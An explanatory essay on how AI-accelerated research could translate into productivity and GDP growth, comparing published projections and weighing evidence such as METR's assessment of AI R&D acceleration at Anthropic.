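The table shows each loss separately for a field with an old growth rate of 1 percent, β at 3, λ at 1 and a fourfold surge. In the third column, n falls from 3 to 2.7 percent, roughly Ide's loss for 30 percent automation. For simplicity, it falls immediately. The rise in β to 3.5 and the halving of each discovery in the last column are purely illustrative. The β column assumes that only future discoveries become harder.

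| Years after the surge | No loss | Lost training (n = 2.7%) | Lost spillovers (β = 3.5) | Discoveries half as large (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 2.25% | 2.2% | 2.05% | 1.6% |
| 25 | 1.55% | 1.5% | 1.35% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.05% | 1.1% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.86% | 1.0% |

Smaller discoveries do the most damage in the first decades, while only the changes to n and β reduce growth permanently. The evidence for any of these losses is too thin to justify changing a central projection by much, so it makes more sense to run them as separate cases. If the estimate of the surge comes from measured progress in the field, such as gains in the efficiency of its algorithms, it already reflects smaller discoveries and narrower search. Only later losses then need a separate allowance, since adding one for earlier losses would count them twice.

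In AI research, where the return to research may be close to 1, a small rise in β could have a much larger effect than in this table. In the earlier example of fully automated research, growth keeps accelerating when β is 0.83. If AI systems that all read the same digests and tried the same ideas raised β by a quarter, to 1.04, growth would slow down instead.

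## Converting faster research into GDP growth

The growth rates calculated so far mostly describe A, the research outcome. GDP growth usually responds less and later. In Charles Jones's accounting, new ideas supply only about 1 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth in US income per person. Even in the most favourable case, where research speeds up tenfold in every field at once, income growth would therefore rise from 2 to 11 percent a year, not to 20. An actual surge will probably cover fewer fields, and companies will need years to put the results to use.

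### A gain counts in proportion to spending

The first step is to turn a research result into a fall in cost. If research halves the cost of batteries, and batteries make up 30 percent of the cost of an electric car, the car becomes 15 percent cheaper to make.

The next step uses the cost-share rule, which economists call Hulten's theorem after a 1978 paper by Charles Hulten. If the cost of making a product falls by 1 percent, productivity in the whole economy rises by 1 percent times that product's share of total spending. For an industry that sells to other companies, that share is its total sales divided by GDP, so chips used in cars and servers count too.

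Suppose an industry accounts for 5 percent of spending and its costs fall by 4 percent a year. It adds 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 percentage points to annual TFP growth. If AI makes the industry's research ten times as fast and its costs fall ten times as quickly, it adds 2 points. If all other industries together add 0.8 points before and after the surge, TFP growth rises from 1 to 2.8 percent. (These rates are in natural logarithms, so a rate of 40 percent means that costs drop by a third each year.)

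AI also raises productivity directly when companies use it in production. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic with Charles Jones as second author, combine the two effects:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × (rise in A + E · D · S)

E is the share of work that AI can affect, D is the share of that work people do with AI, and S is the fall in cost on each task. In one scenario for 2030, these are 30 percent, 40 percent and 0.45. With labour's share at 60 percent, AI in production raises TFP by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. Only the first term, the rise in A, comes from faster research.

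Some research results barely affect GDP. A treatment that adds years of life may be worth a great deal to patients, but most of that value doesn't appear in GDP. Benjamin Jones suggests valuing such results by the healthy years they provide.

### Why fast-improving industries shrink

The cost-share rule uses today's shares, but a surge changes them. When a product gets much cheaper, people buy more of it, but usually not enough to keep their spending on it constant. Korinek and colleagues write an item's share of spending as its original share times its relative cost to the power 1−σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. They set σ at 0.5, so the share is proportional to the square root of the cost. If the cost drops to a quarter, the share drops to about half.

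In the example, the industry's costs fall by 40 percent a year relative to the rest of the economy:

| Years after the surge | Industry's share of spending | Points it adds to TFP growth | Points without the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

After 15 years the industry adds less to growth than it would have without the surge, even though its research is still ten times as fast and discoveries have not become harder. If discoveries do become harder (β > 0), its contribution falls faster. The gains already made remain. After ten years the industry has raised TFP by about 9 percent, and the total could not exceed 11 percent even if its product became free.

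Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. It occurs only if σ is below 1. At σ = 1, the industry's share would stay at 5 percent and the industry would add 2 points every year. Above 1, its share would grow. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. Jones and Tonetti cite the falling share of income that goes to computers, which suggests that σ is below 1 for the kind of product that AI research improves first.

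### Bottlenecks in research and again in production

Benjamin Jones points out that a surge from AI faces what he calls a "double bottleneck" problem. Tasks that AI can't do hold back each research field, and fields that advance slowly then hold back the economy.

Suppose AI does half the research tasks in some fields at a hundredth of the human cost. With θ at −1, research in those fields runs only 3.3 times as fast. If those fields improve industries that account for half of all spending, and every industry previously improved by 1 percent a year, TFP growth rises from 1 to 2.15 percent. As the faster-improving industries' products get cheaper, their share of spending shrinks. With σ at 0.5, this lowers TFP growth to 1.8 percent after fifty years, even if β is zero.

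A bigger surge in the same fields would add little to long-run growth. If research in those fields became ten times as fast, growth would start at 5.5 percent but fall to about 1.9 percent after fifty years. To raise growth tenfold for a long time, AI would have to speed up research in nearly every field that matters to consumers.

Jones thinks health works in a similar way. People depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill. A cure for one cancer leaves heart disease, stroke, dementia and diabetes as they were, so life expectancy rises much less than the progress against that cancer suggests.

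He also argues that a speed-up far short of tenfold would still be important. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But this assumes that the higher rate lasts all 150 years, and a one-off speed-up would probably not sustain it for nearly that long.

### From a result to its use

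Even a result with a large cost share has no effect on GDP until someone uses it. A new drug needs clinical trials, a new material needs a factory, and a company that adopts new software may have to reorganise work around it. The projection should count testing only once, either as one of the research tasks that limit m if A measures approved drugs, or as a delay between A and GDP if A measures promising molecules.

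A simple way to include adoption is to assume that companies close a fixed share of the gap each year between the best methods known and the methods they use. Take the fourfold surge from earlier, with an old growth rate of 1 percent and β at 3, and let companies close a tenth of the gap each year, which makes the average delay ten years:

| Years after the surge | Growth of A | Growth of A in use |
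|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 2.25% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 1.55% | 1.8% |

GDP growth never reaches 4 percent. It peaks at about 2.1 percent after 11 or 12 years, and from then on it is higher than the growth of A, because companies are still catching up with earlier discoveries. Slow adoption makes the peak lower and the surge longer, but GDP eventually reaches the same level as it would without the delay.

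A tenth a year is only an illustration. Anton Korinek and colleagues start from Census Bureau data showing that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. These firms use AI for only some tasks and only some of the time, so the economists put actual use in mid-2026 at about 10 percent of the work AI could affect. People have taken up language models much faster than most earlier technologies. Korinek says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that however capable AI becomes, it won't affect the economy unless people use it.

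### Putting a total and a rate on one footing

Published projections are hard to compare because some give a total gain and others an annual rate. A total gain G over T years equals an annual rate of

ln(1 + G)/T

and an annual rate g kept up for T years gives a total of e^(gT) − 1. A gain of 8.3 percent over six years is thus 1.3 points a year. In the other direction, Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 extra points of growth a year and one of 2.8 points by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, both from 2023. Over ten years these would make output 16 and 32 percent higher. Cunningham's table does not separate the part that comes from faster research.

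An average growth rate doesn't show when the growth happens. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above its path without AI, which adds an average of 4.7 points a year to growth over six years. Almost all of the gain comes after 2027, and GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the last year. The average therefore greatly understates growth at the end of the period, while projecting the final rate forward assumes that the surge continues.

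Projections also differ in whether they measure TFP or GDP. TFP leaves out the extra capital that follows a rise in productivity, so GDP eventually rises by about 1.5 times as much as TFP. The difference is larger when AI replaces workers, because companies need more capital to do the work. In the middle scenario from Korinek and colleagues, TFP is 3.1 percent higher and GDP is 8.3 percent higher, because the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger.

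A forecast of total growth, such as 4 percent, includes about 2 points that the US economy would probably have had without AI, while a forecast of AI's contribution excludes them.

### The same formula with different inputs

Daron Acemoglu, and Philippe Aghion with Simon Bunel, published projections in 2024 that use the cost-share rule but differ by a factor of ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side:

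| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first four rows gives the fifth. The formula for annual rates gives gains of 0.07 points a year for Acemoglu and 0.66 for Aghion and Bunel. On a logarithmic scale, the first row accounts for nearly half of the difference between them. If Acemoglu had used Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent in that row instead of 20 percent, his ten-year gain would triple to about 2 percent.

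Both calculations estimate a one-time gain from using AI in existing work, spread over ten years. Neither includes faster research or growth after those ten years. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Both totals would change if AI could do more kinds of work or became cheaper to use. Multiplying today's cost shares is also less accurate when the savings are large, because the shares change as costs fall.

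### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 and attach no probabilities to them. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and then diverge:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
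| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| A compared with no AI | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

The last row shows how little faster research contributes. The model includes research, with β at 2.86 and λ at 1, but AI speeds it up only by making the economy richer. Research receives a set share of GDP, and the money buys the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy. In the extreme scenario GDP is 32 percent higher, so research input is too. If that lasted, A would eventually be 10 percent higher, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent higher.

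Research involves more cognitive work than most industries, so AI may help it more than it helps the economy as a whole. Korinek and colleagues also leave out some of the feedback from new ideas to further automation, and they describe their estimate of the research effect as probably a lower bound. Suppose AI had instead made all research four times as fast from mid-2026. With their values for β and the old growth rate, A would be 14 percent higher by 2030, and TFP would be about 8 percent higher if everyone used each discovery immediately. If companies closed only a tenth of the gap between available technology and what they use each year, TFP would be 1.4 percent higher. Over such a short period, the speed of adoption matters more than whether research speeds up fourfold or considerably more.

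Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that AI systems that improve themselves would probably drive the extreme scenario. Instead of modeling that process, Korinek and colleagues build its assumed results into the productivity gain on each task, which rises from 57 percent in 2026 to 123 percent in 2030. The scenario therefore shows what such a surge could do to the economy, but gives no evidence that the surge will happen. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics, so they do not describe the long run.

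The assumption about the supply of capital deserves the most scrutiny. In the baseline, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1 percent, the extreme scenario's GDP gain would fall from 32 to 21 percent, and if capital were available without limit at an unchanged return, the gain would be 43 percent. Even the baseline requires rapid investment. Capital is worth about 3.5 years of output, and the extreme scenario has 56 percent more of it in 2030 than a world without AI. The additional machines and buildings would cost more than two years of 2024 GDP, and companies would have to build most of them in about three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues defend assuming a highly responsive supply of capital on the grounds that much of the new capital would be computing power, which a world market can finance and companies can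 build in a year or two.

They also asked 10,980 US adults about AI's abilities and use in 2030 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and growth of 5.3 percent in the final year, close to the substantial scenario. A quarter of the answers implied growth of about 10 percent or more. Thirty-nine percent of respondents expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent think it never will. The model includes such a discovery only as one of eight tasks AI might be able to do, so its growth estimate for someone who expects a scientific revolution includes no extra growth from faster research.

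### Judgements about the next decades

Some leaders and researchers in AI expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Dario Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 percent a year and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of 30 percent or more. The two economists think AI's abilities are already improving explosively, but consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

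One suggested approach is to start from a future level of income and work out the growth rate it implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by an average of 4.7 percent a year. One that grows tenfold in 15 years averages 16.6 percent, and if it continues at that rate it is 100 times as rich after 30 years. Growth would take time to rise, so the later years would have to exceed the average. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling in 15 years would require about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten.

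Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation has to be fast and spread across the whole economy. People have to keep spending on things machines make, rather than on personal services or scarce physical goods. Someone has to buy the extra output, and companies have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. AI has to automate research and make technology improve explosively. Their baseline therefore allows for faster research but not a research explosion within 15 years.

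The last condition may be stricter than necessary. In the economy where machines build machines, annual growth reaches 11 percent after machine productivity doubles once, even without further research. But that economy needs the first two conditions in an extreme form, and judging by past adoption, those are the hardest to meet quickly. The best reason to raise the 4 to 5 percent figure would be evidence that companies were automating physical work and services as quickly as programming.

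Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked several groups for their forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Respondents forecast average annual GDP growth over two five-year periods. They did so first with all possibilities taken into account and then on the assumption of rapid AI progress by 2030:

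| Median forecast | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

The rapid scenario includes AI researchers that can do years of research in months or even days, which implies something like a tenfold speed-up in at least some fields. Assuming this scenario, the median economist still expected growth to rise by only about a percentage point. The economists attributed their overall caution to the stability of past growth, slow adoption, an ageing population, and possible infrastructure shortages. Their forecasts for 2025–2029 show little about such a surge, because the scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. Their forecasts for 2045–2049 are closer to a long-run projection, although a surge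 with a low β could still be under way by then.

The forecasts also span a wide range. For 2045–2049 with rapid progress, the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1 percent and the same chance of growth above 7 percent. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. A higher probability would raise their overall forecast, but not by much. According to Karger and colleagues, most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than how quickly AI would improve. Better evidence on adoption and bottlenecks should therefore change these forecasts more than another jump in benchmark scores.

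### Adding a research surge to a published projection

To make the projections comparable, the next table shows AI's contribution to growth in each. For Moll and Imas, this is their baseline minus 2 percent. For the survey, it is the economists' forecast for 2045–2049 minus 1.7 percent. The 1.7 percent is the usual long-run forecast of governments and private forecasters, and it may already include some effect of AI.

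| Projection | Period | Points AI adds to annual growth | Faster research | Surge or long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 0.07 (TFP) | Not included | One-time gain |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | 0.66 (TFP) | Not included | One-time gain |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2024–2030 | 0.1 (TFP), 0.3 (GDP) | Very small | Surge |
| Same, substantial | 2024–2030 | 0.5 (TFP), 1.3 (GDP) | Very small | Surge |
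| Same, extreme | 2024–2030 | 2.1 (TFP), 4.7 (GDP) | Very small, except in AI itself | Surge |
| Moll and Imas | 10–15 years | 2 to 3 (GDP) | Possible, but not explosive | Surge |
| Karger and colleagues, overall | 2045–2049 | 0.8 (GDP) | To the extent respondents expected it | Closer to long run |
| Same, rapid progress | 2045–2049 | 1.8 (GDP) | Assumed | Closer to long run |

The first two projections count only the use of AI in existing work, so an estimated research surge can be added to them. The estimate first has to go through the steps above, which account for the fall in cost, the share of spending and the delay. The extreme scenario's productivity gain already includes faster progress in AI software, so adding that would count it twice, but a surge in medicine or materials could still be added. The survey's rapid-progress forecasts already include faster research, so nothing should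 be added to them.

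## Telling a temporary surge from a lasting one in the data

Nobody can check most growth projections before the 2030s. But researchers can observe earlier signs of whether a surge will fade, settle at a higher rate or keep building, both in laboratories and in national accounts.

### What each outcome predicts

| Observation | Growth returns to its old rate | Growth settles at a higher rate | Growth keeps rising |
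|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of results divided by growth of outside inputs (people and chips) | Jumps, then falls back | Rises to a new level | Keeps climbing |
| Effect of each new AI generation on research speed | Too small to offset rising difficulty | Just offsets it | More than offsets it |
| Share of research spending on tasks AI can't do | Rises towards 100% | Roughly steady | Falls |
| TFP growth | Rises for years, then falls | Rises and stays up | Rises without levelling off |

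The first row leaves out the work AI does, because the question is how much more a laboratory gets from the same people and chips. In the example with an old growth rate of 1 percent, β at 3 and a fourfold surge, outside research input grows by 3 percent a year. The ratio of the growth rate to the growth of that input is 0.33 before the surge and 1.33 just after it, then falls to 0.94 after five years and 0.75 after ten.

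A laboratory could test the second row by measuring its progress before and after it adopts a new model, while keeping its staff and chips the same. For AI research, the threshold is roughly 15 percent more research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Spending shares need more care, because AI's share of the budget falls as AI gets cheaper unless it also takes over new tasks. With the bottleneck parameter θ at −1, an AI that does half the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost takes 9 percent of the budget. If its cost advantage quadruples and its share stays at 9 percent, it must be doing about two thirds of the tasks. A steady share while AI is getting much cheaper is therefore a sign of continuing automation. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking capital's share of AI research spending and how researchers use their time.

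TFP responds last. If companies close a tenth of the gap to the best available technology each year, then eight years after a one-off surge, TFP growth is still rising even though research has lost more than half of its extra growth.

### Why early data settle little

The next table compares the fading path in this example with one on which growth stays at 4 percent forever.

| Years after the surge | Growth on the fading path | Average growth since the surge | How far A is below the steady 4% path |
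|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 2.25% | 2.9% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27% |

After five years, the level of technology differs by about 3 percent between a temporary surge and a lasting one, which is well within the error of most measures of technology. The growth rates differ more, but growth is noisy. If recessions, booms and measurement errors typically move each year's growth by 1.5 percentage points in either direction, the gap in average growth after five years is no larger than its standard error, and it takes nine years to reach twice that. This assumes the analyst knows that growth jumped to exactly 4 percent, but in practice the size of the jump is uncertain too.

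Researchers can tell a temporary surge from a lasting one much sooner in fields where research input grows quickly, because a one-off surge fades at the rate λn. In AI research, with input tripling every year and both λ and β at 1, a threefold surge would lose half its effect on growth in about three months. The best early evidence should therefore come from AI laboratories, although they have the most reason to keep their data private.

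### More code, and how much more research

The largest reported increases are in the amount of work produced. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the merged code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines itself and warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

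Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what eight times as much code implies for research. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, he found that a researcher's output more than doubled in all the models he tried. Others at METR disagree with him. In the task model with θ at −1, eight times the code means 2.7 times the research if coding used to be half the work, but only 1.6 times if it was a quarter. If half the new lines are worthless, the 2.7 falls to 2.1.

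Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but the company had put them off for a reason, so they are probably worth less per line than the work people chose to do first.

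Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied data from outside the laboratories and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. The task model gives the same pattern if coding is about a fifth of the work behind a release, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

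Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how far AI has automated the company's AI research and development. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26 percent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

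A company's model thus graded its own contribution, so the index may be biased. If it is accurate, the share of work that AI doesn't lead fell from 99 to 74 percent in six months, an annual rate of decline of about 44 percent. The comparable long-run rate of automation in US private business is 1.7 percent a year, though that counts only tasks that machines took over completely. The index is evidence about the size of the surge because it tracks AI's share of the tasks. It doesn't measure how fast research advances or show whether the remaining work will be as easy to hand over.

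### Results that matter

AI can also score well on a research problem without producing a usable result. Anthropic describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weaker model's own performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

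The same caution applies to the finding that Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's staff 64 percent of the time. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a detour, and another Claude model judged the alternatives. The comparison is useful for tracking models over time, but it does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

In mathematics, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, but that number only counts outputs, and not all of the manuscripts have computer-checked proofs. Even where a computer has checked every step, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and other mathematicians have to decide whether the theorem is interesting. The manuscripts came from the same unreleased model as OpenAI's earlier claim to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations,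 which describe the motion of fluids. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call that result an "apparent resolution" in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. One large release can show that AI now produces mathematics it could not produce before, but drawing any conclusion about growth would require comparable releases over several years and the computing power used for each.

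Capability scores are a better measure of results in AI research, because the research aims to produce better models. Epoch AI's index of the best models has risen steadily, by Epoch's estimates about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025 and about 14 in data up to September 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, accelerating curves and other shapes to four measures of capability and tested how well each shape predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). A single new method that raised the trend once would be consistent with both the steady rise and the acceleration.

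### An outside look at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration is METR's newer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal test scores, training data and interviews with staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates an overall acceleration of about twofold, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

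Distinguishing a temporary surge from a lasting one depends largely on data from unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a level effect, meaning a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's unreleased models lie too far above the old trend to fit that pattern.

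METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

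These numbers allow a rough test of whether AI gave research a one-off surge. Scores depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute used to grow four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms supplied a little over 40 percent of the old growth in scores. To raise total growth 1.9-fold by themselves, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as before. A one-off threefold surge would fade too quickly to sustain that rate. With λ and β at 1 and other research input still tripling each year, algorithmic progress would average 1.8 times the old rate over the first year and be only 29 percent faster than the old rate by the end of it.

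If METR's central estimate is right, AI's help probably kept growing during the year as newer models replaced older ones. But a single surge of a little under threefold would be enough to explain the bottom of METR's range. The result also depends on λ and β, since with both at 0.5 a threefold surge would still average 2.1 times the old rate. The calculation can't show whether AI's help will keep growing, so it doesn't establish that the acceleration sustains itself.

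Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's other reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in models generally. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. However, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view changed several times during the assessment.

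Employees' impressions are much less reliable. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, in the same month that METR estimated twofold progress. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, question wording and framing. The gap between the two figures could also reflect bottlenecks, since people can finish their own tasks much faster without the company learning much faster.

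### When Anthropic changed its assessment

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The extra speed must also plausibly come from automated research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

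Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

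Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up were also rising. Mowshowitz reports that its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 times or more in September, and Infobae gives 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, the company told US regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this on future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

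The August conclusion that there was no sustained doubling therefore no longer reflects Anthropic's view. But the November decision is partly a forecast, so it does not count as a second observation alongside METR's. METR's estimate also covers only one company over one year.

### Productivity across the economy

Economy-wide data contain little sign of a research surge so far. Carollo and colleagues reviewed evidence on US investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity, and found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, before the newest models came out.

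Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is more optimistic. He had written that gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. A later revision could go in the opposite direction, and the aggregate figures cannot separate AI from other causes.

Industry data might help tell a temporary surge from a lasting one, since industries that use more AI should gain more. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, takes this approach, and its main model links AI to higher productivity and lower use of other inputs. The results are less robust in a second model, which uses different assumptions about when AI became widespread in each industry. The US accounts have no separate line for AI, so any such estimate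 depends on an indirect measure of its use.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found AI use widespread but shallow. Here too, measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives reported. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and new demand instead of lower costs. That innovation would matter for long-run growth if it includes discoveries that other firms can use, but it could also consist of products that mainly take customers from rivals.

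Small effects on TFP are not evidence that a surge will fade, because they are equally compatible with steady or accelerating research. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. If its costs normally fell by 5 percent a year and AI suddenly doubled that rate, TFP growth would rise by 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect in a few years.

### Judging a claim of lasting acceleration

Growth in inputs is the first thing to check. A laboratory that produces results twice as fast may have doubled its return on research, or it may be using far more computing power. Inputs should include the AI systems doing research. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. A comparison with a year in which people did nearly all the work would miss a large new input if it left out these agents.

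The measured outcome also has to matter for the projection. For AI research that means model capability at a given cost, and for GDP it means cheaper or better products, weighted by how much people spend on them. Code, papers and completed tasks are intermediate steps toward these outcomes.

The data must also cover enough time for a temporary surge to fade. A useful guide to that time is 1/(λn), where n is the growth rate of research input. If λ is 1, it is about 11 months in AI research if input triples each year, 14 years in chips, where research effort grew by 7 percent a year, and 33 years with growth of 3 percent. Data from a much shorter period can establish a surge but are little help in judging how long it will last.

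Easy gains may also be running out. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same piece of code for training a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But if such code made up a tenth of a laboratory's computing bill, even an infinite speed-up would cut the bill by only 10 percent. It therefore helps to know how many resources the next improvement takes and how much of the total it affects.

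Applied to the main claims, these questions give:

| Claim | Inputs counted | Outcome | Time covered | Easy gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code per engineer | People only | Intermediate | About two years | Review may become the limit |
| Claude leads 26% of research work | Share of staff work | An input, not a result | Six months | Remaining tasks may be harder |
| Capability scores rise 1.9 times as fast | METR checked training compute; most other evidence is private | Close to what matters, but easy-to-check tasks | One year | METR saw no limit, with low confidence |
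| 722 mathematics manuscripts | Not part of the count | New results, partly verified | One release | Unknown |

Only the capability scores come close to passing. They are the best available evidence that research has sped up for a full year, in a field where a one-off push should have faded noticeably by now.

### The data that would decide

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks laboratories for specific figures, most of which they already hold or could collect cheaply:

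| Data | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Yearly spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, with a suitable price index | How fast research input is growing, and so the return to research |
| Randomised trials of the gain from a more capable model | How much each AI generation speeds up research |
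| Trials that vary staff and experimental compute at random | Whether a shortage of experiments will stop the acceleration |
| Efficiency gains measured at several training scales | Whether progress would continue if computing power stopped growing |
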